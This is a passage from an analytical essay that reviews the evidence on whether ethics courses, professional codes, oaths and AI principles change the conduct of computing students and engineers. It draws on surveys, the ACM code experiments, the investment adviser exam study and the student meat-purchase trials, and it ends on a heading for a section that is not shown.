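Cech studied engineers in general, and computing students may differ. For *Social responsibility attitudes among undergraduate computer science students* (2022), Kreth, Schiff and colleagues surveyed 982 Georgia Tech students at or near graduation, 184 of them in computing. On a seven-point measure of how far students felt that their professional skills obliged them to help others, computing students averaged 4.84, compared with 5.28 for the whole sample. Computing had a larger share of men, who scored lower than women on average. But after the researchers controlled for gender, race and whether a student was the first in the family to attend college, engineering students still scored 0.36 points higher than computing students, and science students 0.79 points higher.

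The gap is modest. If the scores follow a bell curve, about a third of computing students are above the average for the whole sample. Only 8.9% of the students invited gave usable answers, and those who did may have cared more than the rest. The questions were also about a duty to help, not a duty to avoid harm. A programmer might feel no obligation to write software for a charity and still refuse to write spam.

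Kreth and colleagues surveyed each student once, so they could not tell whether computing degrees reduce students' concern or attract students who have less of it. Earlier research found that engineering students in different fields differed before college, so some of the gap probably comes from who chooses computing. If degrees reduce concern, universities could try to change that, but if students arrive less concerned, an ethics course would have to persuade them to care, which is harder.

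Even less is known about people who build AI. *Shaping AI from within*, a handbook chapter, describes the research on AI developers as limited and often contradictory, but finds that their values differ significantly from the public's.

### Telling awareness, motivation and power apart

The 74% of developers who told Miklian and Hoelscher that they would build the surveillance feature may have had different reasons, which the figure does not separate. One might see the feature as an ordinary security tool. Another might see the danger but want a promotion. A third might refuse if losing the job did not also mean losing a visa. A course might help the first, but the second would need a reason to put other people ahead of the promotion, and the third would need protection from dismissal.

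Motivation and power are especially hard to separate. A developer who says they cannot afford to lose their job may be supporting a sick relative on one salary, or may have become used to a very large salary. Andrew Duca, the founder of a tax software company, told IT Brew that people earning seven figures will ignore a lot. Such people have more power to refuse than they use, but on a questionnaire they could give the same answer as someone living from payday to payday.

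These obstacles can also produce one another. If Vardi is right that a salary can stop people from understanding what is wrong with their work, weak motivation will look like a lack of awareness. A lack of power can also look like indifference. After the dispute over house insurance, the engineer who resigned became cynical. He tried not to get too involved in new jobs, so that he could leave more easily if someone asked him to do something unethical, and colleagues in his next job might well have thought he did not care.

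The most useful evidence comes from cases in which one thing changed and the rest stayed roughly the same. The interviewee who received the life insurance money already had an ethical concern, and the money made it easier to act on. The same engineer reported the crane problem and lost the argument about house insurance. Both cases suggest that power matters, but they involve only two people, both already concerned. Researchers could test motivation by asking what people would give up. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* did something like this by asking computing students whether concerns such as privacy would lead them to rule out particular teams or a whole company when applying for jobs.

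On this evidence, claim (a) is wrong if it means that developers generally don't know their work can do harm. It is more plausible as a claim about motivation, since engineering students seem to lose interest in public welfare and most of the Bay Area developers expected to comply with a troubling request. But some of those developers may have felt they had no real choice. None of these studies measures how many harmful products went ahead because nobody noticed the harm, and how many went ahead because the people who noticed couldn't stop them. Without that comparison, we can't estimate from surveys how much a course in spotting ethical problems would achieve.

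## Does ethics teaching change what people do?

A more direct way to measure what an ethics course achieves is to compare people who took it with people who did not. Students usually finish these courses more interested in ethics and more confident about it, and engineers who remember some ethics training report noticing and acting on more problems at work. But hardly anyone has observed what computing graduates do, so the best evidence on conduct comes from studies of investment advisers and of students' lunch purchases.

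The main difficulty is selection, meaning that people who take a course may already differ from those who don't. Suppose 60 of 100 students who took an optional ethics course later object to a harmful feature, compared with 30 of 100 who didn't take it. The course may have doubled the number who object. But if it attracted students who already cared, all 60 might have objected without it. A compulsory course reduces this problem, and assigning students to courses at random removes it.

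Most of this research bears on claim (c), that teaching ethics would reduce harm. Some of it also bears on claim (b), that a lack of ethics caused the harm. If engineers without ethics training miss problems that similar engineers with training catch, the lack of training has probably let some harmful products through.

### Interest and confidence

*Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* reports that after Harvard tried out its embedded modules, 85% of students agreed that the guest lecture on ethics had increased their interest in the moral issues it covered. Selection is a minor worry here, because the students had signed up for a computing course that included the ethics lecture. But the 85% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many would have said that a good guest lecture on databases had increased their interest in databases.

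At the University of Toronto, Diane Horton and colleagues added two ethics modules to an early programming course. Afterward, students were more interested in ethics and technology, and more confident that they could identify, raise and discuss ethical issues, according to the Embedded Ethics Education Initiative's *Publications and Presentations*. In 2023 the same group reported on students who had ethics modules in several courses. The first module helped again, but students who had more than one in a term gained no extra confidence. Scores fell between terms, and a new module returned them to roughly their earlier level.

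This result is disappointing for embedded ethics, because the Harvard teachers had expected the effect to compound, but in Toronto each new module seems only to have restored what students had lost since the last one. The way the effect was measured may partly explain this, since a student who already feels confident after one module cannot score much higher after three, even if they are getting better at spotting problems. Horton and colleagues concluded that occasional modules throughout a degree may be enough to keep students' attitudes positive. But if the gains shrink over a break between terms, they may not last through several years in a job without refreshers.

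In 2024 the Toronto group studied whether the modules had helped students who had gone on to work placements in industry or research to recognise and deal with ethical issues at work. The results were encouraging, though the researchers called for further study. The evidence came at least partly from the students' own accounts, and someone who enjoyed a module may credit it with helping them notice a problem they would have noticed anyway.

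All these results bear on claim (c), but only on the early steps towards it, because a student can find ethics interesting without going on to prevent any harm.

### More faith in employers and in technology

*Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 464 people in the United States with some computing education, more than half of them undergraduates. It compared the roughly 62% who had completed a course in computing ethics or professionalism with those who had not. Respondents rated their agreement with a series of statements on a scale from 1 to 6.

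| What the statements measured | Example, in paraphrase | Link with having taken a course (β) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in oneself | I could voice my views on ethical issues in a joint project | 0.30 |
| Confidence in employers | Workplaces respond when employees raise ethical concerns | 0.27 |
| Techno-solutionism | The right techniques can always correct bias in a dataset | 0.17 |
| Valuing ethics training | Every software engineer should learn about the social impact of software | 0.11 |

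The β in the last column is a standardised coefficient, so it can be compared across measures with different spreads. It adjusts for age, gender, ethnicity and whether the person was still a student. On the original scale, people who had taken a course scored about two-thirds of a point higher on confidence in themselves and about 0.4 points higher on techno-solutionism, the belief that technology alone can solve social problems.

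The last of these differences should worry ethics teachers. An engineer who has learned that a résumé screener may discriminate, but who also believes that the right technique can always correct bias, might adjust the data and ship the product. Amazon could not be sure that such a fix had worked. An earlier paper, *Development of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (Padiyath, Guzdial and Ericson, 2025), warned that teaching ethics inside technical courses can lead students to trust technical fixes too much. This does not quite explain the survey result, because the question was about dedicated ethics courses, where students have less reason to expect a technical answer.

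Confidence in employers also has a drawback, since it may be mistaken. The engineer whose manager threatened to fire him over the house insurance software would have been wrong to expect a hearing. Still, people who expect one are probably more willing to speak. The relevant analysis included 278 respondents who had worked in the industry. Of these, 132 had met an ethical concern there, and those with more confidence in themselves and in employers were somewhat more likely to have acted on it. Confidence may have led them to act, or acting and being heard may have given them confidence. The study links courses to confidence and confidence to action, but does not link courses directly to action.

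Self-selection could explain all these differences. Padiyath and colleagues asked only whether people had completed a course, and some of those courses were presumably optional. An optimistic student might choose an ethics course, expect employers to listen and trust technology to solve problems. People with more confidence in employers did tend to be more techno-solutionist (a correlation of 0.44). The survey is therefore weak evidence for claim (c), and it raises the possibility that some ethics teaching encourages techno-solutionism, which critics such as Green blame for bad technology.

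### Foreseeing harm

Many ethics courses teach with cases in which something has already gone wrong. Students can become good at judging these cases without getting better at foreseeing new problems. *Psychological Measurement of Technology Ethics Education using the REGAIN Empirical Framework* (Foster-Hanson, Oktar and colleagues, 2025) sets out to measure foresight and cites infinite scroll as a case where it was lacking. Google funded the research.

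Researchers studied an undergraduate technology ethics course that ran in spring 2023. Students learned several ethical theories, discussed cases of social harm and role-played members of a software team who had to make decisions with little information. At the end of the term, 67 of the course's 132 students completed a survey, as did 315 students with similar majors and backgrounds who had not taken the course.

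Each student imagined developing four products, such as facial recognition software. The first two descriptions mentioned no ethical concerns, and the last two spelled them out. Students rated on a seven-point scale how much each situation involved ethics. The average rating was 5.77 among those who had taken the course and 5.20 among the others.

Foster-Hanson and colleagues predicted that the course's effect would depend on whether the description spelled out the ethical concerns. It did not, and they concluded they had no evidence that the course particularly improved students' ability to anticipate harms nobody had pointed out. That conclusion may be too pessimistic. Before students reached the questions that mentioned ethics, they wrote down what a developer should consider, and those who had taken the course were more likely to use words such as "fairness" or "bias", whichever kind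 of description they had read. But people who have just spent a term on technology ethics will have these words in mind, and writing "bias" is much easier than working out that a particular hiring tool will mark down applicants from women's colleges.

The course may also have changed how students would make decisions. They were more inclined to look for more information and to ask people with different experiences, and they gave more weight to society's goals (5.72 against 5.36) and less to their employer's (4.74 against 5.13). They thought the consequences of technology were harder to predict, and were no more confident in their own decisions. They were also more likely to think that developers normally put their careers first.

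This differs from Padiyath's survey, where people who had taken a course were more confident in themselves and in employers. The two surveys used different questions, so their results do not strictly conflict. But the course that Foster-Hanson and colleagues studied included whistleblowers who had struggled to raise the alarm and research on how organisations fail, which give students less reason to be optimistic. If that explains the difference, the content of an ethics course matters a good deal, and studies that record only whether people have taken one will not show its effect.

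Selection is a serious problem here too, because these students had chosen the course and only half of them took the survey. The researchers planned to test everyone before and after, but only 33 students on the course completed both surveys. The students with earlier results had started out much like the comparison group, though slightly less open-minded. This is reassuring, but with so few people, only a large difference would have shown up. The study bears on claim (c) and suggests that a course can make students more alert to ethics, at least in their survey answers and for a while.

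Students may not use everything they learn. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* describes research by Hedayati-Mehdiabadi, who asked students in a computing ethics course to make hypothetical decisions, such as whether to meet a deadline by delivering software that might have bugs. Few used the ethical theories they had studied.

### What engineers report doing

Erin Cech, who found that engineering students lose interest in public welfare during their degrees, has also studied whether training affects what engineers do at work. For *Learning to prioritize the public good* (2024), she and Cynthia Finelli, a professor of electrical engineering, surveyed a representative sample of engineers working in the United States. Those who had learned about their duties to the public in engineering classes were more likely than others to have noticed an ethical issue at work and to have acted on one. Training from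 employers, professional societies or other parts of college had little connection with either. Nearly a third said they had never had any such training.

In The Conversation's *Are tomorrow's engineers ready to face AI's ethical challenges*, Cech reports on a survey of more than 500 engineers. Those who had formal ethics training at college were 30% more likely to have noticed an ethical issue at work, and 52% more likely to have acted on one. If 20 in 100 untrained engineers had noticed an issue, for example, 26 in 100 trained ones would have.

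People have to notice a problem before they can act on it, so the larger second figure does not necessarily mean that training did more for courage than for awareness. If both percentages refer to all engineers, not only those who had noticed a problem, then trained engineers were 30% more likely to notice one, and those who noticed were only about 17% more likely to act (1.52 / 1.30 ≈ 1.17). Most of the increase in action would then come from more engineers noticing problems.

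In the University of Michigan College of Engineering's *Educating People-First Engineers*, Cech offers an explanation for why classes seem to work better than training at work. She says that students learn early which courses count, so putting public welfare into a technical course shows them that it is part of the job. She also says that companies have reasons not to offer training that would lead their engineers to question what they are building. If she is right about companies, incentive problems of the kind Green describes also affect whether companies offer ethics training.

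These results support both (b) and (c), since engineers without training seem to miss problems that others catch. However, the survey relied on engineers' memories of their training, sometimes from many years earlier, and those who care about public welfare may remember ethics classes better. They may also have chosen programmes that offered such classes. The weak results for workplace training are some evidence against the memory explanation, because if concerned engineers remembered all their training better, those who recalled workplace training should also have reported more noticing and acting. These results don't address the possibility that concerned engineers chose programmes with ethics classes, because people choose their degree more freely than they choose their employer's compulsory training. The survey also did not show whether the action worked, and it would count both mentioning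 a problem to a colleague and stopping a product launch as doing something.

A smaller survey from 2022 gave 120 engineers similar imaginary problems, to avoid differences in what they had encountered at work. In *Does Public Welfare Responsibility Training in Engineering Education Shape Engineering Professionals' Reasoning*, Cech, Finelli and two co-authors asked the engineers to imagine that their boss was falsifying data about a new phone camera. In one version the boss hid that the camera's materials were toxic, and in another that it worked badly on some skin tones. A third concerned access for disabled people, and a fourth concerned reports of sexual harassment in the team.

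Engineers who remembered some undergraduate training in ethical responsibilities were much less likely to call the problem irrelevant to their work, by a full point on a five-point scale. But they were hardly any more comfortable about reporting their boss. Engineers who had other kinds of training, such as in the social consequences of design, were slightly more comfortable, but the differences were no larger than half a point and could have been due to chance. The type of problem mattered more. Compared with engineers who read about toxic materials, those who read about harassment were more likely, by almost a full point, to say that reporting it would be outside their comfort zone.

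In terms of Rest's model, training seems to have helped these engineers recognise a problem as theirs, but did much less to make them willing to act. The researchers assigned the problems at random but not the training, so the trained and untrained engineers could have differed before any training took place. The sample also came from an online platform and was not representative.

Cech and a colleague interviewed more than 60 master's students in electrical engineering and computer science. Most recognised that AI could do harm, but many did not feel equipped to respond to an unethical situation. One asked the interviewer, "Do YOU know who I'm supposed to go to?" Finelli and Cech have since started a course that covers whistleblowing and how to write an opinion article, and *Learning to be Public Welfare Watchdogs* (2025) describes a master's-level course meant to improve how students recognise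 and respond to such problems. This kind of teaching addresses Pappas and Berne's complaint that ethics courses neglect action, but it cannot ensure that students will have someone to go to.

### Choosing a job

Students looking for a first job can act on what they have learned before any employer has power over them. In *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, Mohamed Abdalla and colleagues surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. Nearly all had received some ethics teaching, in a separate course or in modules. Respondents ranked what mattered to them in a job, with 1 as the most important.

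On average, respondents ranked pay first, at 2.31, followed by professional development opportunities, work-life balance, location and workplace culture. Ethical concerns came last of the six listed factors, at 5.01. About 65% of respondents had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

The survey then looked for conflicts between what people said and where they had applied. For example, people who objected to military uses of their work but had applied to a company with military contracts were shown examples of those contracts and asked whether this changed their mind. Only 55% of the people with such a conflict said they were now less likely to apply. Of those who said it made no difference, about a fifth explained that the salary and prestige outweighed their concerns. Others thought all large companies did such things, or wanted to know more about the particular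 role. One American wrote that an application was "contingent on how much they are willing to buy my morals from me", and several Canadians wrote that they were desperate for any job.

The survey had no comparison group of students who had not been taught ethics, so its results don't establish whether the teaching failed. The teaching made no difference to students' priorities if untaught students would also have given ethics an average rank of 5.01, but it helped if they would have ranked it lower, at 5.8 for example. The volunteers may also have been more interested in social questions than other students, as people who answer unpaid surveys often are. If so, computing students in general care even less about ethics when they look for work.

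Ethics can still affect which jobs people take, even if they rank it low. Pay differs between almost any two job offers, but ethics may matter only when one of them comes from, say, a weapons manufacturer. Someone could rank pay first and still refuse that job at any salary.

The survey therefore provides little evidence about (b), and about (c) it shows only that a normal amount of ethics teaching does not usually lead students to put ethics first. This contradicts the most optimistic hopes for such courses, but it is a high standard, since few people in any profession would rank ethics above pay when choosing between ordinary jobs.

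The answers also suggest two ways to improve the teaching. One is to discuss job choices. Abdalla and colleagues read the ethics syllabuses from the six institutions with the most respondents, and only one treated students as future workers with responsibilities. The other is to cover neglected issues such as military uses of technology, because syllabuses may influence which issues students worry about. An earlier study by Fiesler and colleagues found that none of the courses they examined covered military uses, while just over half covered privacy. In the job survey, 48% of respondents had no concern about military uses of their work, one of the lowest levels of concern about any issue. Widder and colleagues found that working engineers often raise military uses as a worry. Several other things could explain the difference, including patriotism, which some of the Americans mentioned.

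The other is to tell students what their classmates think. About 22% of respondents were strongly concerned about working for a company that invades people's privacy, but only 1% thought strong concern was the typical view in their field. For military work, 30% were concerned and 17% thought their field was. People who believe nobody agrees with them have less reason to speak up or organise. A teacher could correct this misperception in ten minutes by surveying the class anonymously and showing the results on the screen.

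Abdalla and colleagues expect teaching to have limits, and suggest that it will have most effect when students have real alternatives. They point out that some American law graduates can have their loans forgiven if they work in public service. A similar scheme for programmers would reduce the financial cost of an ethical choice for people who already want to make one.

### Ethics teaching in other fields

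Researchers have evaluated ethics teaching in business and science for much longer than in computing. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Business Ethics Instruction* (Waples, Antes and colleagues, 2009) combined the results of 25 programmes and found an average effect of about 0.3 standard deviations, which the researchers considered minimal. An effect of that size would move a typical student from the middle of the class to about the 62nd percentile. *Are Ethics Training Programs Improving?* (Watts, Medeiros and colleagues, 2017) combined 66 studies of ethics teaching in the sciences, with more than 10,000 participants, and found an average effect of about half a standard deviation.

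These averages mostly reflect knowledge and reasoning, so they are an uncertain guide to conduct. Moral judgment and behaviour have a correlation of 0.3 to 0.4. Even if better judgment were the whole reason for that correlation, a course that improved judgment by half a standard deviation would improve behaviour by only 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations. Selection affects some of the studies, and researchers often evaluate their own courses and may be slower to publish disappointing results. Published studies probably exaggerate the effects of ethics teaching at least somewhat, though nobody knows whether they do so as much as published studies of nudges did.

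Ethics professors have had far more training in ethics than any engineer will get, but it does not seem to have made them behave much better. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, found that 60% of ethicists thought it wrong to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, which was not clearly different from the figure for other professors. The comparison cannot show whether studying ethics changed what the ethicists ate, but it gives reason to doubt that people who have thought hard about a question will act on their answer.

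### Student lunches

Students seem to be easier to influence. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each group read an article, discussed the subject for 50 minutes and could also watch a video. The researchers obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 students, so they did not have to rely on students' accounts of their meals.

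Before the class, 52% of the larger purchases in both groups included meat. Afterwards the figure fell to 45% among students who had studied meat and stayed at 52% among those who had studied charity. Students who had studied meat were also more likely to agree that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical (43%, compared with 29% of the charity group).

Selection cannot easily explain this, since the students did not choose their topic. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, a later paper by the same researchers, reported another decline. In a separate experiment, Jalil, Tasoff and Vargas Bustamante gave students a talk about meat's effects on climate and health, and those students were still buying less meat three years later. So the effects of a single session do not always fade as confidence did between terms in Toronto.

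Teaching can therefore change what people do, which is the minimum that claim (c) requires. But the conditions were favourable. The teaching concerned one specific action, the reading argued for one side, and students could act on the lesson by ordering something else at their next meal, without asking a manager or risking a job. A typical technology ethics course tries to improve students' reasoning about problems they have not met yet, and leaves the conclusion to them.

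### Investment advisers

Investment advisers are more like engineers, since they face financial pressure at work, and American regulators record their misconduct. Many qualify by passing the Series 66 exam. In 2010 its organisers cut the share covering rules and ethics from 80% to 50% to make room for technical material. Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020) used this change in *Can Ethics Be Taught?* to compare advisers who had studied more ethics with those who had studied less.

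Among advisers who worked for the same employer in the same place and year, those who had passed the older exam were about a quarter less likely to commit misconduct. They were also more likely to leave an employer during a scandal, which suggests that they had learned something about acceptable conduct as well as a list of rules.

The advisers could choose between the two versions only by taking the exam earlier or later, so selection is a smaller problem than in any of the computing surveys. Still, people who entered finance after 2010, when the financial crisis was a recent memory, may have differed from those who entered earlier. Comparing colleagues in the same office does rule out the possibility that one group worked for worse companies.

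This study supports both claims for finance. Advisers who had studied less ethics committed more misconduct, so a lack of ethics training seems to have caused some of the harm. Restoring the old exam would probably prevent some of it. The study is also evidence that incentives don't fully explain the misconduct, because colleagues in the same office face much the same pressures.

An ethics course for programmers is unlikely to have the same result. Advisers had to pass the exam to work, and they could lose their licence for breaking the rules it covered. The study therefore supports Sharma's licensing proposal more than it supports an optional course. Advisers also have more control over the harm. An adviser can decide not to sell a pensioner an unsuitable investment, and the employer may well be glad to avoid a lawsuit. An engineer who dislikes infinite scroll has to persuade a company to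 give up a feature that is legal and makes money.

Some decisions in software are more like the adviser's. A programmer often decides alone whether to record a user's exact location when the city would do, or whether to test a tool on people with dark skin. The evidence from advisers and lunches gives some reason to think that teaching could improve these decisions, and a university could test this fairly cheaply. It could give an ethics module on privacy to half the sections of a large programming course, chosen at random, and a different module to the rest. Some months later, it could ask all the students to build the same small app, without mentioning ethics, and count how many in each group collected data the app did not need.

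## Do codes and principles change decisions?

A written code is much easier to provide than a course, since an employer can send it to every developer in an afternoon. The ACM intends its code to serve as a basis for ethical decisions. Evidence that it does would support claim (c), that supplying what technologists lack would reduce harm. So far, showing people the ACM code has not detectably changed what they say they would do, but the experiments were too small to rule out a moderate effect.

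### An experiment with the ACM code

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) asked 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half of the participants, chosen at random, learned that the company's culture rested on the ACM code. They saw a short version of the code and could open the full text. The control group learned only that the culture rested on strong ethical standards.

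Everyone then read 11 short scenarios and, for each, chose between two actions or answered "unsure". Most came from questions that programmers had posted on an online forum, on subjects such as collecting user data and being honest with customers. In one, the choice was whether to write software that cheats an official test, as Volkswagen's did. The researchers preferred scenarios on which people in a pilot study had disagreed, because people don't need a code to make an obvious choice.

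Among both students and professionals, people who had seen the code did not answer any of the 11 vignettes significantly differently from those who had not. The researchers could check whether students had looked at the code, and excluding the two who barely had made no difference.

The table shows how many professionals chose the first of the two actions, A, in four of the vignettes.

| Vignette | Shown the code | Control group | Difference in points (rough 95% interval) |
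|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting user data | 15 of 49 (31%) | 22 of 56 (39%) | −9 (−27 to +9) |
| Copying work data to a personal drive | 5 of 49 (10%) | 6 of 56 (11%) | −1 (−12 to +11) |
| Writing software to cheat a test | 21 of 49 (43%) | 21 of 56 (38%) | +5 (−13 to +24) |
| Another intellectual property question | 35 of 49 (71%) | 28 of 56 (50%) | +21 (+3 to +40) |

On user data, the difference is 30.6% − 39.3% = −8.7 points. Its standard error is √(0.306 × 0.694 / 49 + 0.393 × 0.607 / 56), or about 9.3 points. This measures how much the difference could vary because of chance in who was assigned to each group. The 95% interval extends about twice that far on either side, so the result is compatible with the code making people anywhere from 27 points less likely to 9 points more likely to choose A, including no effect at all.

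An effect of 27 points would be very large. By comparison, the class on meat ethics reduced the share of students' purchases that included meat by 7 points. To have a good chance of detecting even a 10-point effect on a question like this, the researchers would have needed more than 350 people in each group.

The students' answers on user data leaned the same way as the professionals' (8 of 29 students chose A after seeing the code, against 15 of 34 in the control group), so the code may have had some effect on this question. But picking out the most promising of 11 questions afterwards is risky, as the last row of the table shows. Its interval excludes zero, so on its own it would look like a real effect. But if the code did nothing and the answers to different questions were unrelated, there would be a 43% chance (1 − 0.95¹¹) that at least one of the 11 looked significant. McNamara and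 colleagues corrected for this, and no significant difference remained. The students showed practically no difference on the question in the last row.

The cheating vignette is more discouraging for supporters of codes. The ACM code requires computing professionals to be honest, avoid harm and respect the rules, so it fairly clearly rules out writing the software. Even so, 42 of the 105 professionals said they would write it, and the share was slightly higher among those who had seen the code. The true effect of the code could still be a reduction of as much as 13 points, but it clearly did not dissuade most of the people inclined to cheat.

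The control group also learned that the company cared about ethics, a limitation that more participants would not have fixed. The experiment therefore measured only what a written code adds to that assurance, and a code might make more difference at a company that never mentions ethics. Participants also reported only what they would do, with no deadline or manager to worry about.

Nineteen students said afterwards that they recognised the Volkswagen story. None of them had been willing to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers may learn more from notorious cases than from a code. That is plausible, but the researchers did not randomise who knew the story. Students who follow the news may be more cautious anyway, or they may have remembered what the scandal cost Volkswagen.

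The study has been presented as showing more than it did. *NC State's Code of Ethics Doesn't Influence Decisions of Software Developers* announced the result in its headline, but in the text Murphy-Hill said only that the team could not find an effect. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), an evaluation of AI guidelines, called the results "disillusioning". Several earlier studies in other fields had found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, while others had found no difference.

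### Newer experiments

In *Codes of ethics in IT*, Kluge Corrêa, William Santos and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with 225 IT students and professionals, using a multimedia version of the ACM code. They also found no measurable effect on answers to ethical dilemmas. If the two groups were about equal in size, the margin of error on a typical question would be around 13 points, so this study could also have missed a moderate effect. But a second null result makes a very large effect less likely. Kluge Corrêa and colleagues describe their version as passive and suggest testing more active ways of using a code.

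Unlike the previous two experiments, *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) examined work that the participants produced. About 400 machine learning engineers wrote programs to predict people's scores on a maths test from details in a job application. Most were on a university training course, where the task was graded homework, and the rest were freelancers. Nearly a third of those on the course had already worked as software engineers at household-name companies.

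The researchers randomly divided the engineers into four groups. The first received data that under-represented some kinds of people, a common problem with real records. The second received data without this fault. The third received the faulty data with a plain reminder that algorithms can be biased. The fourth received the faulty data, the reminder and a short guide to correcting the fault. The researchers then compared the programs' predictions with the real scores of 20,000 people.

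Faulty data caused most of the bias. The reminder made predictions more accurate, but mainly by reducing variance. Variance is random error in either direction, while bias is consistent error in one direction, such as always predicting women's scores five points too low. The reminder apparently made engineers more careful but did little about the bias it mentioned. Engineers who understood the guide did reduce bias, but most did not follow it, and on average their programs were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder.

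These engineers had every reason to predict accurately, so conflicting incentives cannot explain why the reminder did so little to reduce bias. They seem to have lacked technical skill or better data. Cowgill and colleagues also found no evidence that women wrote less biased programs than men, which is some evidence against the suggestion that a team with more women would have built a fairer résumé screener than Amazon's. But averaging a man's predictions with a woman's gave better results than averaging two men's, because men's errors tended to resemble one another.

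### Reminders and oaths

The hope that a brief moral reminder can keep people honest comes largely from an experiment that Mazar, Amir and Ariely published in 2008. They asked 229 people to write down either as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember or ten books they had read in high school. Everyone then searched grids for numbers that added up to 10, with a chance of winning $10 for each grid they solved. Some could keep their worksheet and just report a score, so they could cheat without being caught. In this group, people who had listed books claimed to have solved 4.22 grids on average, compared with 2.77 for people who had listed commandments. Participants who could not cheat solved about 3.1, so the reminder seemed to have stopped the cheating altogether.

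Ten years later, 25 laboratories repeated the experiment with 5,786 people, using a procedure approved by the original researchers. Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018) report in *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)* that people with the chance to cheat claimed, on average, 0.11 more grids after recalling the commandments, with a 95% interval from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more. At the favourable end of that interval, the reminder would reduce claims by about a sixteenth as much as in the original experiment. This null result is much more informative than the one for the ACM code because the sample was large enough to rule out even a small benefit on this task.

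Some honesty oaths have done better. In *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025) had 21,506 British and American participants play an online game in which they could gain money by evading tax. Some participants first took one of 21 honesty oaths. Ten of the oaths raised tax compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best one nearly halved evasion. The other 11 made no significant difference, and experts failed to predict which would work best.

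This gives some support to the idea of a Hippocratic oath for engineers, but its supporters should test the wording before asking anyone to swear to it. The players had to keep their promise of honesty in only one matter, with no employer asking them to break it. An engineer's oath would have to cover many kinds of decision, some made years later.

### The comparison with medicine

Medicine also has codes and oaths, and many people think they work there. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), Mittelstadt named four things that medicine has and AI development lacks: common aims, with a duty to put the patient first; a long professional history with shared norms; proven methods for turning principles into practice; and strong legal and professional accountability.

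The point about aims is mostly right. A doctor and a patient usually both want the patient to recover, and the law expects the doctor to put the patient's interests first. A developer works for an employer whose paying customers may be advertisers or insurers. The engineer who objected to rounding map coordinates was defending homeowners against his own client. Private hospitals also want to make money, but a doctor who puts profit before a patient breaks a professional duty that developers usually don't have.

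Computing's shorter history as a profession explains less. Its norms seem weak, since only 39 of the 105 professionals in the vignette study knew that the ACM had a code, 46 years after it issued the first one. But medicine's much older traditions did not prevent the Tuskegee study, which continued until 1972. Doctors already had principles, but a law Congress passed in 1974 led to review boards with the power to reject research on human subjects.

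AI developers have more methods for applying principles than they did in 2019, including standard forms for describing a model's limits and software for measuring bias. It is less clear that they use these methods well, and most of the engineers in Cowgill's experiment did not follow even a short guide. A code alone gives developers little help. In *Ethics in the Software Development Process*, Gogoll (2022) points out that values such as privacy and transparency can conflict, so developers can pick the one that supports what they already wanted to do. They may also conclude that the code permits almost anything, or consult it only after they have built the product. Gogoll recommends that teams discuss ethics throughout development, but thinks management should decide whether to build a product at all.

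Accountability is probably the most important difference. The investment advisers who behaved better after studying more ethics could also lose their licences, and the ACM cannot threaten programmers with that. Legislators could make AI developers accountable, even though they could not give the field a long history, and principles might then have more effect there too. It is hard to tell how much of doctors' good conduct comes from principles and how much from the threat of losing a lawsuit or their licence.

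### What practitioners know and say they do

Published AI principles look similar, but how much agreement reviewers find depends partly on which documents they choose and how broadly they define a theme. *Ethics Practices in AI Development* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer, 2025) summarises an analysis of 36 prominent documents in which fairness appeared in all of them, privacy and accountability in 97%, transparency in 94% and human oversight in 69%. It also cites a review of 47 guidelines that found fairness and accountability in only 20 each and transparency in 14. Green thinks the agreement is superficial because it hides disputes about what the principles mean and how to balance them.

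Baldwin and colleagues also surveyed 414 people from 43 countries in August and September 2024, including 307 with experience of developing AI. Most of these 307 were at least somewhat familiar with the principles: about 92% with data protection and privacy, 89% with transparency, 88% with accountability, and 76% with democracy and the rule of law, the least familiar principle. Managers knew the principles best. Security and privacy specialists knew most of them least well, with the exception of privacy.

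About 68% of respondents with development experience said they always or often considered ethics principles in their work, and 12% said they rarely or never did. People who knew the principles better also reported considering them more often. Among people with similar experience and knowledge of AI regulation, each extra point on a five-point scale of familiarity was associated with about 0.3 points more on a five-point scale of use. Familiarity may lead people to use the principles, but people also learn about principles because their jobs require using them.

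The survey did not examine what anyone built, so respondents may have considered a principle and then decided against it. Two-thirds of them came from Prolific, a survey website that paid them an average of $12.58 an hour. Few senior AI engineers would work for that, so the sample may not represent the people who make the most important decisions. *Bridging the gap* (2025) gives a less optimistic picture. Its interviews with managers and executives suggested that companies apply AI principles less widely than one might expect, and it recommends that managers turn the principles into rules for developers.

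Some developers already write such rules, though for coding agents, which are AI systems that write and change code. Developers often give these agents a file of standing instructions. *Ethics by Configuration* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) examined 40,079 of these files from 8,893 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In 61.5% of the projects, at least one instruction matched one of the Australian government's eight AI ethics principles. Accountability usually became a requirement to get a person's approval, and transparency became an instruction to report honestly on the work done.

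These rules are more specific than most published principles, but narrower in purpose. They mostly concern the developers and maintainers who work with the agent, less often the users of the finished software, and rarely society or the environment. Gao and colleagues counted any instruction whose content fitted a principle, so some of these rules may simply be good engineering practice. They did not test whether agents follow the rules. For specific limits, they suggest permission settings, which can block an action however the agent interprets its written instructions.

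### When principles become expensive

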